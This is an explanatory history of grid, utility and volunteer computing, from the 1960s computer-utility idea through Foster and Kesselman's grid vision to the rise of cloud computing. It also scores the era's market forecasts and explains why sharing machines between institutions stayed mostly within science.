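# What Grid Computing Predictions Reveal About Forecasting Computing Infrastructure

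## What were grid, utility and volunteer computing?

Grid computing, utility computing and volunteer computing are ways of using computers that belong to somebody else. Between the mid-1990s and the late 2000s, researchers, vendors and market analysts predicted that one or another of them would let people draw computing power from a network as needed, much as they draw electricity. Computing on demand did arrive, but mostly as cloud computing, in which a few companies rent out machines in their own very large data centres. The computer scientists Ian Foster and Carl Kesselman concede in *The History of the Grid* (2022) that events did not always go as they and the grid's other pioneers had expected.

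People in the field used these terms loosely. By 2002 there were compute grids, data grids, campus grids and knowledge grids. In *What is the Grid?*, Foster (2002) repeated a critic's joke that the whole thing was a "funding concept", with some sympathy for the sceptics. It helps to ask who owns the machines in each model, who pays, and who decides what runs.

Grid computing pools computers that belong to different institutions, typically universities and national laboratories, through shared software and common protocols (agreed formats for requests between machines). Middleware sits between the scientist's application and the machines and handles logins, job submission and file transfer. The usual middleware was the open-source Globus Toolkit. *Cloud Computing and Grid Computing 360-Degree Compared* (Foster, Zhao and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical job, which copies input data to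 a site, runs a program for 60 minutes on 100 processors and sends the results to a file server. The job waits in the site's queue until 100 processors are free. Scientists usually didn't pay for this. On TeraGrid, which linked more than a dozen American sites, each project had an allowance of processor hours, and a larger allowance required a more elaborate proposal. An institution that added its own machines to the pool could use everyone else's.

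Utility computing means selling computing by metered use, as electricity companies sell power. Foster and colleagues treat it as a business model rather than a kind of infrastructure, so a seller could in principle charge for metered use of a computing grid, a mainframe or a warehouse full of cheap servers.

Volunteer computing runs scientific work on computers whose owners donate spare computing time. The best-known project, SETI@home, used home computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. These machines are often unreliable and poorly connected, and scientists don't control them, so Foster and Kesselman stress that the software has to cope with wrong answers. They class volunteer computing as a type of "desktop grid", along with schemes in which a company or university uses its own idle office machines. The difference is again who owns the machines,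 since volunteers can withdraw theirs at any time, while a university controls its own.

In cloud computing, customers rent processing, storage or software on demand from a provider that owns the data centres. Foster and colleagues wrote in the late 2000s that Amazon charged by the hour for each rented machine and by the gigabyte-month for storage, and that customers needed only a credit card. This metered rental makes the public cloud a form of utility computing. Unlike a grid, a cloud has a single company that owns the machines and is responsible for them.

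| Model | Who owns the machines? | Who pays? | Who decides what runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid computing | Many institutions, each its own | The institutions, largely from research budgets; users spend an allowance of hours | Each institution, under sharing rules it has agreed with the others |
| Utility computing | The seller, or the seller's suppliers | The customer, by metered use | The customer |
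| Volunteer computing | Members of the public | Volunteers pay for the machine and its power; the project pays for its servers | The project chooses the work; the volunteer chooses the project |
| Cloud computing | One provider | The customer, usually by metered use | The customer, within the provider's terms |

### The computer utility of the 1960s

The comparison of computing with public utilities is older than the internet. *As a Utility* (Lindh, 2016), a history of the metaphor, cites a 1958 publication in which Walter Bauer, an American computer specialist, proposed one or more giant computers for every large metropolitan area. Organisations would keep only input and output equipment on site and buy computer time "much the same way that the average household buys power and water".

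Most later writers start instead with John McCarthy, then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who gave a lecture there in the spring of 1961 for the institute's centenary. His subject was time-sharing, in which one computer serves many people at separate terminals by switching rapidly among them. People wanted to share computers because they were expensive. The blog post *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), a reader's notes on the 1962 book that printed the lecture, puts the price of a large machine with about a hundred terminals and the equivalent of roughly four megabytes of memory at about six million dollars. If time-shared computers became the standard, McCarthy said, "computation may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. Subscribers would connect by telephone line and pay only for the capacity they used, but could use all the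 programming languages of a very large system. McCarthy also expected some subscribers to sell services to others, according to the longer quotation in MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011).

Later accounts of this remark contain errors. MIT Technology Review quotes McCarthy as saying "computing", but the printed lecture, as Lindh quotes it, has "computation". Foster (2008), in *There's a Grid in them thar Clouds*, dated the remark to 1960, while Foster's later papers dated it to 1961. Foster and Kesselman wrongly trace the idea to McCarthy's experience with Multics, an MIT time-sharing system that came out of work done after the lecture. Fano (1964), in *The MAC System*, gave a more reliable account, written within a few years of the lecture. It reported that McCarthy's views were largely the consensus of a committee that had just studied MIT's future computing needs, and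 that MIT first demonstrated an early version of its Compatible Time-Sharing System in November 1961, some months after the lecture.

Robert Fano led the MIT project that built what he called an experimental computer utility, in service from November 1963. It had 108 main terminals (teletypes and electric typewriters), mostly on the campus, and the supervisory program limited use to 24 at a time. Fano compared the computer of the day to the early steam engine, which could do far more than any person or animal but could not supply power to individuals in the amounts they needed. Electrical distribution had solved that problem for mechanical work, and a computer utility might do the same for what he called logical power. But Fano thought the analogy captured only one aspect of a computer utility. He thought customers would benefit more from sharing programs and data, and from the chance for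 people with common interests, such as designers working on different parts of one system, to work together through the machine.

*The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), a magazine article, suggested that online computing from a commercial "information utility" might be as common by 2000 as telephone service was in 1964, in a passage that Lindh quotes. The fullest treatment was *The challenge of the computer utility* (Parkhill, 1966), a book of some 200 pages by the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill. Parkhill saw a utility as essentially a service that many users share, each paying a small part of its cost, but thought computer utilities would be far more varied and complex than power or telephone companies. Lindh's summary of Parkhill's forecasts includes computerised shopping, electronic libraries for lawyers and other professions, automatic publishing and changes to the monetary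 system. Parkhill also expected industrial espionage, surveillance, censorship and unemployment.

Leonard Kleinrock of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) extended the idea from single machines to networks. On 3 July 1969 UCLA announced that it would host the first node of the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. In the press release Kleinrock predicted "the spread of 'computer utilities'", which would serve homes and offices across the country as electric and telephone utilities did. Foster and Kesselman date the remark to when the node was switched on, but Kleinrock (2010) writes in *An Early History of the Internet* that the release came out two months before the equipment arrived. Looking back, he thought he had anticipated web-based services and a connection available anywhere, but admitted that he had missed social networking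 entirely.

Firms sold time on shared computers in these years, but later lost much of that business to small, cheap machines. Lindh found that comparisons between computing and utilities were relatively rare in the 1980s and early 1990s.

### The grid

Fast research networks brought it back in the early 1990s, when American laboratories used experimental high-speed links to couple distant supercomputers. One machine could, for example, handle the atmosphere in a climate model while another handled the ocean. In *The Grid*, an article for physicists, Foster (2002) credits a demonstration project named I-WAY with bringing this work to ordinary scientists. For one week in November 1995, I-WAY joined 11 experimental networks and connected computers and other equipment at 17 sites across the United States and Canada. Researchers used it for some 60 demonstrations, from distributed calculation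 to shared virtual reality. Foster and others wrote its software, I-Soft, which gave users a single login and a common scheduler across all the sites. Foster and Kesselman describe I-Soft as a precursor of the Globus Toolkit. In their history, they date I-WAY to 1994 and report about 50 application groups, but 1995 is the better date because the 2002 article was written closer to the event and specifies the week and month.

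Foster, of Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, and Kesselman, of the University of Southern California, then produced the book that set the field's agenda, *The Grid: Blueprint for a New Computing Infrastructure*. Foster dates it to 1998, while Lindh and some others cite it as 1999. It defined a computational grid as hardware and software that provides "dependable, consistent, pervasive, and inexpensive access to high-end computational capabilities". This definition doesn't require many owners, and a modern cloud would meet it fairly well. Multiple ownership became part of the definition two years later, when Foster, Kesselman and Steve Tuecke redefined the grid around "virtual organizations", groups of people and institutions that agree on what they will share, with whom, and on what conditions.

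The name came from the electric power grid, and it referred more to the network than to the electricity. A passage that Lindh quotes from the book argues that the revolutionary development at the start of the twentieth century was the transmission and distribution of electricity, rather than electricity itself, because they made a standard service cheap, reliable and available to everybody. Foster and Kesselman's later history explains the parallel. A power grid supplies power on demand, achieves economies of scale by combining many sources of supply, and works only because many suppliers and consumers connect to one another. Customers need not know which plant their power comes from, and the hope was that scientists would care as little about which laboratory ran their jobs.

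The book warned that analogies are "dangerous things" and that computation differs from electricity in many respects. In a 2003 talk, for example, Foster said that buyers of electricity can at best hope for it to be reliable and cheap, whereas a pool of computers can amount to more than the sum of its parts, as reported in *Ian Foster at CTO Forum* (Udell, 2003).

### Foster's three-point checklist

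In July 2002, when companies were applying the word "grid" to all sorts of products, Foster proposed a test. A system counts as a grid if it coordinates resources that lack central control, using standard, open and general-purpose protocols, and delivers "nontrivial qualities of service".

Under the condition about control, the computers and their users answer to different authorities, so the system has to handle questions of security, payment and membership that don't arise inside one computer room. Sun Grid Engine failed this condition because it had complete control of the machines it managed. Open protocols matter because they let new partners join without custom-built software. In 2002 Foster still accepted networks of idle desktop PCs as first-generation grids, although their protocols were arguably too specialised. Quality of service covers response time, throughput, availability,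 security, and the ability to obtain several machines at once. The combined system should be significantly more useful than its parts are separately. The Web did not qualify because it gave access to resources in many places but could not coordinate their use.

In 2002, Foster thought the checklist fitted large scientific projects such as TeraGrid best. But in their later history, whose timeline stops in 2011, Foster and Kesselman wrote that "no current system fulfills all three criteria". TeraGrid and the grid that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, joined many institutions without a central authority and relied heavily on open protocols, but they could promise users only a limited quality of service. Amazon Web Services had the most impressive service of any grid-like system, but it lay entirely within one company. Foster and Kesselman wondered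 whether their definition had been too strict.

TeraGrid was still under construction in 2002 and Foster was judging it partly by its design, which helps explain the change of verdict. Still, the definition had combined sharing between owners with dependable service, and a decade later the best examples of each were different systems. Commercial clouds were also weak on openness. Foster complained in 2008 that their methods were mostly proprietary, and that the idea of providers passing work to one another, as electricity companies do with power, had not yet emerged.

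### Timeline, 1961 to 2006

- 1961: McCarthy suggests in a spring lecture that computation may become a public utility. In November MIT demonstrates its first time-sharing system.
- 1963: Fano's experimental computer utility begins serving users at MIT.
- 1966: Parkhill publishes *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*.
- 1969: Kleinrock predicts "computer utilities" in July. UCLA connects the first ARPANET node in September.
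- 1995: I-WAY links 17 North American sites for a week in November.
- 1998: Foster and Kesselman's book sets out the plan for a computing grid.
- 1999: SETI@home starts sending work to volunteers' home computers.
- 2002: Foster publishes the three-point checklist.
- 2006: Amazon starts renting out storage (S3) in March and computers by the hour (EC2) in August.

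## What was predicted for the grid, and what happened?

McCarthy and Kleinrock did not say when the computer utility would arrive. Several promoters of the grid gave both a date and a quantity, but most of the quantities are very hard to check.

The earliest prediction came from Foster and Kesselman (1998), who expected the computing power available to users to rise a thousandfold within five years and a hundred-thousandfold within ten. In *Computational Grids*, the opening chapter of their book, they attributed only a factor of 10 in five years and 100 in ten to better chips, so changes in how people obtained computing had to supply another factor of 100 by 2003 and 1,000 by 2008. Using idle machines would not be enough. PCs and workstations were busy about 30% of the time, and Foster and Kesselman thought better sharing might double that. They expected a larger gain, a factor of a thousand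 or more, from giving people access to large machines when they occasionally needed them. Someone who runs a seismic simulation only after a major earthquake needs a very large machine briefly, and immediate access to one is as good as owning it.

There is little sign that the city planners and engineers Foster and Kesselman had in mind got anything like this by 2003. The ten-year forecast was more accurate. In January 2008, Foster described the prospect of reaching more than 100,000 computers with only a credit card. The reasoning also holds up, since occasional access to very large facilities is much of what cloud customers buy. But Foster and Kesselman did not foresee who would own the facilities. In 1998 they conceded that the effect of economics on grids was "not well understood", and they asked where economies of scale in computing might lie but did not answer.

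By 2002 Foster's main forecast was about standards. In his checklist article that July, he called common protocols between grids the most critical problem facing the field. He hoped that "in the near future" a system would have to use the Open Grid Services Architecture, a set of standards then in preparation, to count as part of the Grid, just as a computer must use the Internet Protocol to be part of the internet. IBM, Microsoft and Sun supported the effort. In an interview published two days after the article in *Girding for Grid Battle* (Chen, 2002), Foster doubted that anyone could feasibly develop a proprietary grid technology.

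Others expected the grid to spread as the Web had. *Utility Computing and Global Grids*, a 2006 survey by Yeo, de Assunção and colleagues from Rajkumar Buyya's laboratory at the University of Melbourne, predicted that utility computing through grids would follow the Web's course from scientific project to general business use. In Datamation's *Grid Computing Means Business*, an IBM vice president for grid sales made a similar comparison with the internet of the 1990s. The evidence in the Melbourne survey was thin. It noted a gradual rise in business projects and cited a 2004 poll in which 93% of companies were seeking or adopting ways to become more "adaptive", which need not involve a grid.

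### Putting a price on the grid

In about 2002, Information Age's *The grid groundswell* reported that none of the major market research firms had published a figure for grid computing, possibly because they could not decide what to count. Vendors made their own predictions. Mike Nelson of IBM said grid computing would make up 5 to 10% of companies' spending on information technology (IT) within five years. The head of Avaki, a grid software start-up, expected a "huge market" between 2005 and 2010.

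IDC, one of the largest research firms, predicted a worldwide grid market of more than $12 billion by 2007. Datamation reported that IDC's analysts counted the full value of every computer connected to any grid. A company that installed grid software on servers it already owned, or would have bought anyway, therefore added the price of all those servers to the "grid market". HPCwire's *IDC Meeting at SC06 Includes Five Year Forecast* (2006) gives IDC's figures for high-performance computing, the field in which grids began. That whole market was worth $9.2 billion in 2005 and was expected to grow by about 9% a year, to roughly $10.9 billion in 2007. So the grid forecast could come true only if grids spread well beyond scientific and technical computing, or if the counting rule included a great deal of ordinary equipment.

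Insight Research Corporation, a smaller American firm, published the most dramatic forecasts. In February 2005 it predicted that worldwide grid spending would rise from $714.9 million that year to about $19.2 billion in 2010, as IT World Canada reported. The next edition, which Insight Research Corporation (2006) announced in June 2006, started from $1.8 billion in 2006 and reached about $24.5 billion in 2011. The first forecast implies growth of about 93% a year for five years:

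(19.2 ÷ 0.7149)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.93

The same calculation for the second edition gives annual growth of about 69%. The two editions' starting figures are hard to reconcile, because spending would have had to grow by about 150% between 2005 and 2006, and even the first edition's rapid growth rate gave only $1.4 billion for 2006. The second edition's headline figure was higher because it was for a year later, but the forecast was less optimistic. Steady growth of 69% a year implies about $14.5 billion for 2010, a quarter less than Insight had forecast for that year sixteen months earlier.

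Two IDC forecasts for Europe are easy to confuse, because both put a market at 1.8 billion by 2008. One was €1.8 billion for utility computing. Lionel Lamy, an IDC research manager, told an IBM conference that this market was worth about €350 million and could grow by 35% a year, according to Silicon Republic. At that rate, it would take about five and a half years to reach €1.8 billion, which suggests that Lamy spoke in about 2003. The other forecast, in Information Age's *Market data*, was $1.8 billion for grid servers in Western Europe.

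Celent, a research firm that covers the financial industry, made a far more modest forecast in *Grid Computing* (2006). It expected financial firms to raise their spending on grid projects from just over $100 million in 2006 to nearly $500 million in 2010. The 2006 figure is about an eighteenth of Insight's $1.8 billion total for that year, even though Insight thought that manufacturers and financial firms accounted for much of the early spending. Either manufacturers were spending a great deal, or the two firms were counting different things.

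| Source | Date | Forecast | Target year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Kesselman | 1998 | 1,000 times more computing power for users, then 100,000 times | 2003, 2008 | Little sign of the first; cloud companies were beginning to offer something like the second |
| Foster | July 2002 | Standard protocols that every grid must use | "Near future" | Some standards took hold in science, few in business |
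| IBM's Mike Nelson, in Information Age | About 2002 | 5–10% of companies' IT spending | About 2007 | No known count |
| IDC, in Datamation | Undated | Grid market above $12 billion | 2007 | No known count |
| IDC, in Silicon Republic | About 2003 | European utility computing, €1.8 billion | 2008 | No known count |
| IDC, in Information Age | About 2004 | Western European grid servers, $1.8 billion | 2008 | No known count |
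| Insight, in IT World Canada | February 2005 | Grid spending from $714.9 million to $19.2 billion | 2010 | Next edition implied about $14.5 billion; no known count |
| Celent | February 2006 | Financial firms' grid spending from just over $100 million to nearly $500 million | 2010 | No known count |
| Insight Research Corporation | June 2006 | Grid spending from $1.8 billion to $24.5 billion | 2011 | No known count |
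| Yeo and colleagues | 2006 | Grids follow the Web from science into business | None | Businesses adopted the cloud instead |

### Doubters at the time

Reasons for caution often appeared in the same documents as the forecasts. Lamy, who gave the €1.8 billion figure, also said that there was "a lot of interest but very few sales" and that utility computing would not really happen in Europe until 2010. Insight's president, announcing growth of nearly 70% a year, added that the software was still a challenge to use and that the main standards were "somewhat unstable".

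In 2005, Jeff Kaplan, who ran the consulting firm THINKstrategies, doubted that smaller businesses would build grids, because specialists were expensive and grids took work to run. He thought these businesses might do better to rent computing from someone else's grid and pay for what they used. In the same article, IBM's grid manager in Canada was sure that "the train has left the station" but could not say when grid computing would arrive.

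Network Computing's *Grid Confusion* (2004) reported that 87% of 333 business-technology executives had no plans to use grid computing in 2004, though the share planning a project had risen from 8% to 13% in a year. The research firm Forrester surveyed 149 large North American companies and found that only a quarter were using grids to process huge amounts of scientific or engineering data, which Forrester considered their proper purpose. More than half said they used grids with databases and other back-office software. These answers show that companies understood the word "grid" loosely, which casts doubt on any market total that depended on asking them whether they had one.

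*Analysts See Big Year for Grid* (Shread, 2006) reported a more hopeful forecast from analysts at the 451 Group, who had studied about 150 commercial grids. They expected grid technologies to "start to cross the chasm into the enterprise" in 2006. But they thought standards had so far contributed "less than zero" to commercial grids. Software from two leading suppliers could not share machines, and major banks had asked the suppliers to fix this.

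### The market that changed its name

By 2007 companies were dropping the word "grid". Harris (2007), the editor of the trade publication GRIDtoday, noted that United Devices, which had made its name with software for using idle PCs, now called itself "The Experts in Application-Centric Virtualization". (Virtualization means running software imitations of whole computers, called virtual machines, so that one physical machine can do the work of several.) HPCwire's *Cloud Takes Best in Show but HPC Trumps It in Survey* (2008) reported that GoGrid, which had won a trade-show award for the best clustering or grid product in 2007, won best in show a year later. Its chief executive took this as a vindication of cloud computing. In the same report, an executive of a database firm said the firm avoided advertising its product as a data grid because "the g-word" scared customers. GRIDtoday itself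 became On-Demand Enterprise in August 2008.

The larger vendors followed in February 2009, when IBM and the hosting company Savvis both announced cloud services, according to Network Computing's *IBM, Savvis Get Cloud Fever* (2009). Both had sold computing services for years under labels such as "utility" and "on-demand", and they insisted that "cloud" was more than a new buzzword. The claim had some substance, since Savvis customers could now change the size of a rented virtual machine as often as they liked, on a monthly contract.

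Search counts can't show how much of grid computing's decline was in the technology and how much was in the use of the term. Tel-Zur's *The End of Grid Computing?* (2007) pointed to falling Google searches for "grid computing". *Another dead technology* (2007), a post on the blog West Coast Grid, fairly replied that nobody searched for "information superhighway" any more either, though the internet was doing fine. William Fellows of the 451 Group had already predicted, in a Computerworld article quoted in Grid Tech's *Grid Computing Term may fade?* (2007), that grids would matter more in 2007 while vendors used the term less.

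Better evidence comes from grid researchers. In February 2009, about twenty of them, from universities, computing centres and companies including IBM and Microsoft, met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The workshop summary, *The Future of Grid Computing* (Dagstuhl, 2009), concedes that "despite significant investments in the grid concept, the number of users is not increasing". The participants thought the comparison with electricity had raised hopes of quick success by hiding how varied computers and computing services are. They also saw no sign that the mass market would take up grids as it had the internet. The paper that followed, *Perspectives on grid computing* (Schwiegelshohn, Badia and colleagues, 2010), acknowledges that the number of users lagged behind early proponents' forecasts. The summary contains no user counts, so we can't tell how large the shortfall was.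 But the participants had good reason to report success, which makes their admission fairly convincing.

The spending forecasts are harder to score. None of the research firms appears to have published a later figure for what customers had spent on grids, and by the target years many of the products had another name. The firms' rules for what counted as grid spending were also too broad to reconstruct. *Grid Computing Market Research Report* (Dhapte, 2025) puts the grid computing market at $4.71 billion in 2024, about a quarter of what Insight had expected for 2010, but this figure is little help because the report divides the market into private, public and hybrid cloud.

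### A forecast that came out right

In October 2008 IDC (2008) predicted that spending on IT cloud services would grow almost threefold, to $42 billion by 2012, or 9% of revenue in five segments of the IT market. Four years later IDC put spending on public IT cloud services in 2012 at more than $40 billion.

The two definitions seem close but may not be identical. Both cover IT services sold over the internet, and both refer to five segments. Information Age listed the later five as applications, system software, platforms for building software, servers and basic storage. The 2008 announcement did not name its five or limit the forecast to "public" services. By 2012 IDC was counting only services offered to "a largely unrestricted marketplace of potential users", according to the definition quoted in Silicon Republic's *Global spending on public IT cloud services to approach US$100bn by 2016*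 (2012). The following year's count left out clouds dedicated to a single customer, according to CRN's *Second Phase Of Public Cloud Estimated To Reach $107B In 2017*. If the 2008 forecast did include such private clouds, the comparable outcome would have been somewhat higher than $40 billion. IDC also produced both the forecast and the estimate of the outcome, and it made that estimate before the year had ended. Its figure of $47.4 billion for 2013 makes a total of about $40 billion for 2012 look reasonable.

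IDC's next long-range forecast was also close. In 2012 it expected nearly $100 billion in 2016. Early in 2017 it forecast a 24.4% rise to $122.5 billion for that year (MacTech, 2017), which implies about $98.5 billion for 2016. The totals still depended heavily on definitions. Gartner (2016), a rival research firm, forecast $204 billion for public cloud services in 2016, but $90.3 billion of that was advertising.

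The good forecast would have been hard to tell from the bad ones by tone. Celent announced that grid computing had "finally hit the tipping point", and IDC's 2008 cloud forecast used the same chasm metaphor as the 451 Group had in 2006. Even confusion about terminology was interpreted in opposite ways. In April 2008, *There's an Analyst Lurking in that Business* (Flores, 2008) discussed a GRIDtoday editorial, based on conversations with a Forrester analyst, that blamed waning interest in grids partly on nobody knowing what the word meant. Two months later, Gartner (2008) argued that the confusion surrounding "cloud computing" was a sign of its potential.

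The market's starting size was a better guide. Threefold growth to $42 billion implies that customers were already spending around $15 billion, presumably in 2008, so the market had to grow by about 30% a year. Insight's first forecast required a market of less than $1 billion to grow 27-fold.

The verdict on the grid forecasts also depends heavily on how "grid" is defined. If it meant any computing bought over a network in 2005, then cloud spending counts as grid spending. On IDC's path, that spending would pass $19 billion in about 2009, which makes Insight's forecast for 2010 look slightly cautious. But the commercial market was tiny if "grid" meant pooling machines across owners. Foster wrote in 2008 that no viable commercial grid providers had emerged until recently, and by the recent exceptions he meant Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

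### Four claims

The grid forecast contained at least four claims, which fared differently in science and in business, so it makes little sense to give the forecast a single grade.

| Claim | In science | In business |
|---|---|---|
| People will get computing on demand | Partly: large shared pools, but limited guarantees of service | Yes, from cloud companies |
| The machines will belong to many independent owners | Yes | No |
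| Open standards will join the systems together | Partly: for logins and file transfer | No |
| The market will reach a given size by a given date | Fewer users than proponents forecast | No score possible for grids; IDC's cloud forecast was close |

The claim about computing on demand deserves more credit than it usually gets. Lamy's date of 2010 was a good guess, and many companies went on to rent, as Kaplan had advised. In about 2002, Rick Hayes-Roth, a Hewlett-Packard technology chief, told Information Age that "economies of scale will dictate" data centres run by outside companies. However, IDC forecast that software rented over the internet would make up nearly two-thirds of public cloud spending in 2017, so total spending greatly overstates the market for raw computing power, which the grid's founders had mostly talked about.

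Scientific institutions did share computing resources through grids, but less freely than the designers had intended. Foster and Kesselman write in their later history that dedicated teams built each large grid through "(painfully) negotiated" agreements, whereas the original vision was for partners to assemble systems as needed. Businesses shared very little. Insight had expected rapid growth in grids shared between partner companies and in grids open to the public, but in 2008 DataSynapse, a leading supplier of grid software to banks, said that only 5 to 10% of its customers had connected even their own separate grids.

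The grid community had some success with standards. Its extensions for moving large files and for letting a program act on a user's behalf came into wide use, mainly in research. But the large scientific grids still worked poorly with one another, and commercial clouds ran mostly on the kind of proprietary technology that Foster had thought unfeasible in 2002. The Dagstuhl participants concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a general need for grids that could work together. If they were right, Foster's hope for a computing equivalent of the Internet Protocol failed partly because few customers wanted one.

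### Did the grid fail?

StorageMojo's *Was it ever alive?* reproduced a slide from a late 2007 Sun Microsystems meeting that read "The Grid is Dead". The slide listed as causes contradictory marketing, unmet expectations and systems that served one specific community and did not scale. The presentation argued for new grid software, so the presenters had a reason to criticize the old software. Several readers of the post objected that banks and universities were running grids every day, and one wrote that the idea would continue as cloud computing.

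Foster and Kesselman take roughly this second view. Some fifteen years on, they write, "the Grid more or less exists", and they count Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as part of it, along with the international networks that analyse physics and climate data. A speaker in September 2008, whose abstract CERN (2008) published, was more enthusiastic and said that cloud computing had at last made the grid vision a reality. IBM's *The Benefits of Cloud Computing* presented the cloud as the next phase of grid, utility and on-demand computing, and said IBM had pioneered all three. IBM had an obvious interest in that account because it had marketed grid computing for years.

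The second reading is right about the service but much weaker on how it would be supplied. Derrick Harris, who had edited GRIDtoday, told Data Center Dialog (2009) that grids had offered capacity on demand only to certain kinds of application, which had to be adapted first, whereas the cloud offered it to many more with far less work. Customers got computing when they needed it, but the prediction that thousands of institutions would supply it through shared protocols was wrong, except in science. Foster and Kesselman's own history supports this distinction. It describes commercial clouds as alternatives to the software that manages machines at a single site, and says that the core problem of the grid agenda, coordinating computers that belong to different owners, remains.

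## Why did sharing computers between institutions stay mostly within science?

Companies rarely pooled computers with one another, partly because many people had to agree before a program could run on another institution's machine.

One example is the grid that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened in 2003. Its first service, LCG-1, joined ten computing centres in Europe, the United States and Asia that were preparing to handle data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *LCG-1 User Guide* (Donno and Sciabà, 2003) sets out the steps a physicist had to follow to use the service. *Failure Management in Grids* (Neocleous, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2007) catalogues failures on EGEE (Enabling Grids for E-sciencE), a larger European grid that used closely related software.

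### One job, step by step

The physicist first needed a certificate, a digital file that proves its holder's identity. Certification authorities, usually one per country, issued these files. Each authority had its own procedure, and users had to find out for themselves which one to approach. Every site on the grid had to trust that authority. Users also had to protect the secret key that came with the certificate. They registered in a web browser, which needed the certificate in one format, while the grid software needed it in another. Foster and Kesselman later called managing these files "a major obstacle to adoption" and a possible security weakness. By about 2011, few users still had to manage them, because online services linked to university logins did it instead.

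A user then had to join a virtual organisation, the group whose rules determine who may use what. In *The Anatomy of the Grid*, Foster, Kesselman and Tuecke imagined "mutually distrustful participants" who would each keep final control of their own machines and could limit when and for what purpose others used them. LCG-1 had five virtual organisations, one for each of the four LHC experiments and one for the team building the grid. An experiment usually admitted only its own collaborators, and could expel them. Each site also kept a list that matched certificates to local accounts, so admitting one person meant changing files at many sites, and someone missing from a site's list could run nothing there.

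The physicist then logged in to a machine that had the grid's user software, using an account that a local administrator had to provide, and created a proxy, a temporary certificate that lets distant computers act on the user's behalf without holding the permanent key. A proxy was typically valid for twelve hours, and if it expired while the job was running, every later request failed. On Grid2003, an American grid of 27 sites, jobs for the LHC's CMS experiment averaged about 42 hours, according to Foster, Gieraltowski and colleagues in *The Grid2003 Production Grid*. LCG-1 had a service for renewing proxies, but each site decided whether to install it.

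To find a free machine, the physicist sent a resource broker a short file describing the program and its requirements. The broker looked up each site's current load in a directory and the data's location in a catalogue, then picked a site. This worked only if every site reported its state correctly. A site that published wrong details could receive jobs it had no suitable machine to run, and if the directory failed, the broker failed too.

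The chosen site received the job through the Globus Toolkit. A Globus program called the gatekeeper accepted the request, the site checked the user's certificate against its list of accounts, and the job went to whatever queueing software the site already used. Globus supplied the security system behind certificates and proxies, a protocol for submitting and monitoring jobs, a directory of machines, and GridFTP, a protocol for moving large files. It mostly left queueing to the sites, so a site could join without changing how it ran its computers. But whether a job ran then depended on the site's settings. At the University of Cyprus, staff had misconfigured the scheduler, so 30 test jobs accumulated in the queue although there was room to start four of them at once. Elsewhere, a time limit that was too short could kill a job before it finished.

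Small input files travelled with the job through the broker, while large ones stayed at storage sites. The broker could send the job to a centre that already had a copy, or the job could fetch one over the network if the site had enough disk space and its firewall allowed the transfer. The machine running the job could also break down. When one overheated in Cyprus, the scheduler kept listing the lost job as running, and an administrator eventually had to delete its records by hand.

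When the program finished, small output files went back to the broker for the physicist to collect. Large results went to a storage site and were listed in the catalogue, where colleagues could find them. If the broker failed at this stage, the results could be late or lost.

Jobs often failed because they depended on so many components. Neocleous and colleagues report that 65% of jobs succeeded in two drug-design runs on EGEE in August 2005, and only 48% in a nine-month study of brokers in south-eastern Europe. On Grid2003, about 70% of the jobs for two LHC experiments succeeded, and the team attributed about 90% of one experiment's failures to problems at the sites. The main causes were full disks, overloaded gatekeepers and network interruptions.

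These figures somewhat understate the grid's reliability, since users' own mistakes also caused failures, and stable programs at well-run Grid2003 sites succeeded more than 90% of the time. A physicist with thousands of similar jobs could also resubmit the ones that failed. A company that needed a particular answer by the next morning would have found failures much harder to accept, especially as no central administrator could log in to a distant site and repair it.

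### Software that did not travel well

A job that reached a distant computer might still not run there. When grid work began, several types of processor and several versions of the Unix operating system competed for customers. The spread of Linux removed many of these differences, but sites still kept files in different places and had different versions of the libraries (shared code) that programs rely on. Some grids asked every site to adopt a few common settings, which required another agreement. Virtual machines later reduced the problem by letting users bring a whole software environment with them.

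The design also ruled out much of what businesses do with computers. Sandholm and Lee (2015), in *Notes on Cloud computing principles*, note that grids ran batch jobs, which start, calculate and stop. Local administrators would not give outsiders full control of expensive machines. So a retailer could have used a grid to analyse its sales, but not to run its website.

Foster's hopes for common standards in 2002 depended largely on the Open Grid Services Infrastructure (OGSI) specification, and then on its successor, the Web Services Resource Framework (WSRF). Both were meant to standardize a few common tasks across all grid software, such as finding out what a resource could do and controlling how long it stayed available. They extended Web services, a family of formats that programs use to call one another over the internet, and several groups implemented them, including Globus. But the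 usual programming tools for Web services supported the two specifications poorly, industry politics got in the way, and people became disappointed with Web services in general. Foster and Kesselman concluded that the specifications were "too ambitious, requiring buy-in from too many people for success". They also complained that researchers wrote other grid standards only because their contracts required it, often with encouragement from European funding agencies.

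The failure of the OGSI and WSRF standards probably did only modest damage. LCG-1 ran on older Globus components, and Globus kept its earlier job-submission interface alongside the new ones. William Fellows of the 451 Group wrote in HPCwire in October 2005 that early adopters in business wanted a single set of standards but did not seem to care much about standards when they built a grid.

### No prices and no power plants

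The economic obstacles were more serious. Because research grids allotted computing time by project instead of selling it, they needed elaborate rules about who could use what. Sandholm and Lee think these rules hindered commercial uptake, and that smaller businesses in particular preferred to pay for what they used. Several start-ups tried to create markets where sites could sell spare capacity. Foster and Kesselman think the founders were right that grids could not spread widely without payment, but wrong to expect many competing sellers. Cloud computing turned out to have a few large sellers, mostly charging fixed prices.

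Without payment, owners had little reason to share. An institution that lent out its machines gave up computing time for a vague promise of help later. Even on Grid2003, whose members had joined to share, scientists tended to favour their own virtual organisation's machines. The grid's processors were 40 to 70% busy, against a target of 90%. Reluctance to share was not the only cause, because some sites did not accept long jobs or lacked the disk space for them. But idle machines alone were not enough to persuade people to send their work elsewhere.

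The large supercomputer centres, by contrast, already had more work than they could handle, which made experiments with computing on demand difficult, as Foster and Kesselman (2020) recall in *Translating the Grid*. Giving customers immediate access means keeping machines free, and a publicly funded centre with a long queue can hardly justify that. For much the same reason, scientists seldom ran one calculation across several supercomputers at once, except as a demonstration. When companies began selling grid products, there were "no power plants, in effect", as Foster and Kesselman put it. Customers could buy grid software, but no large supplier sold computing on demand.

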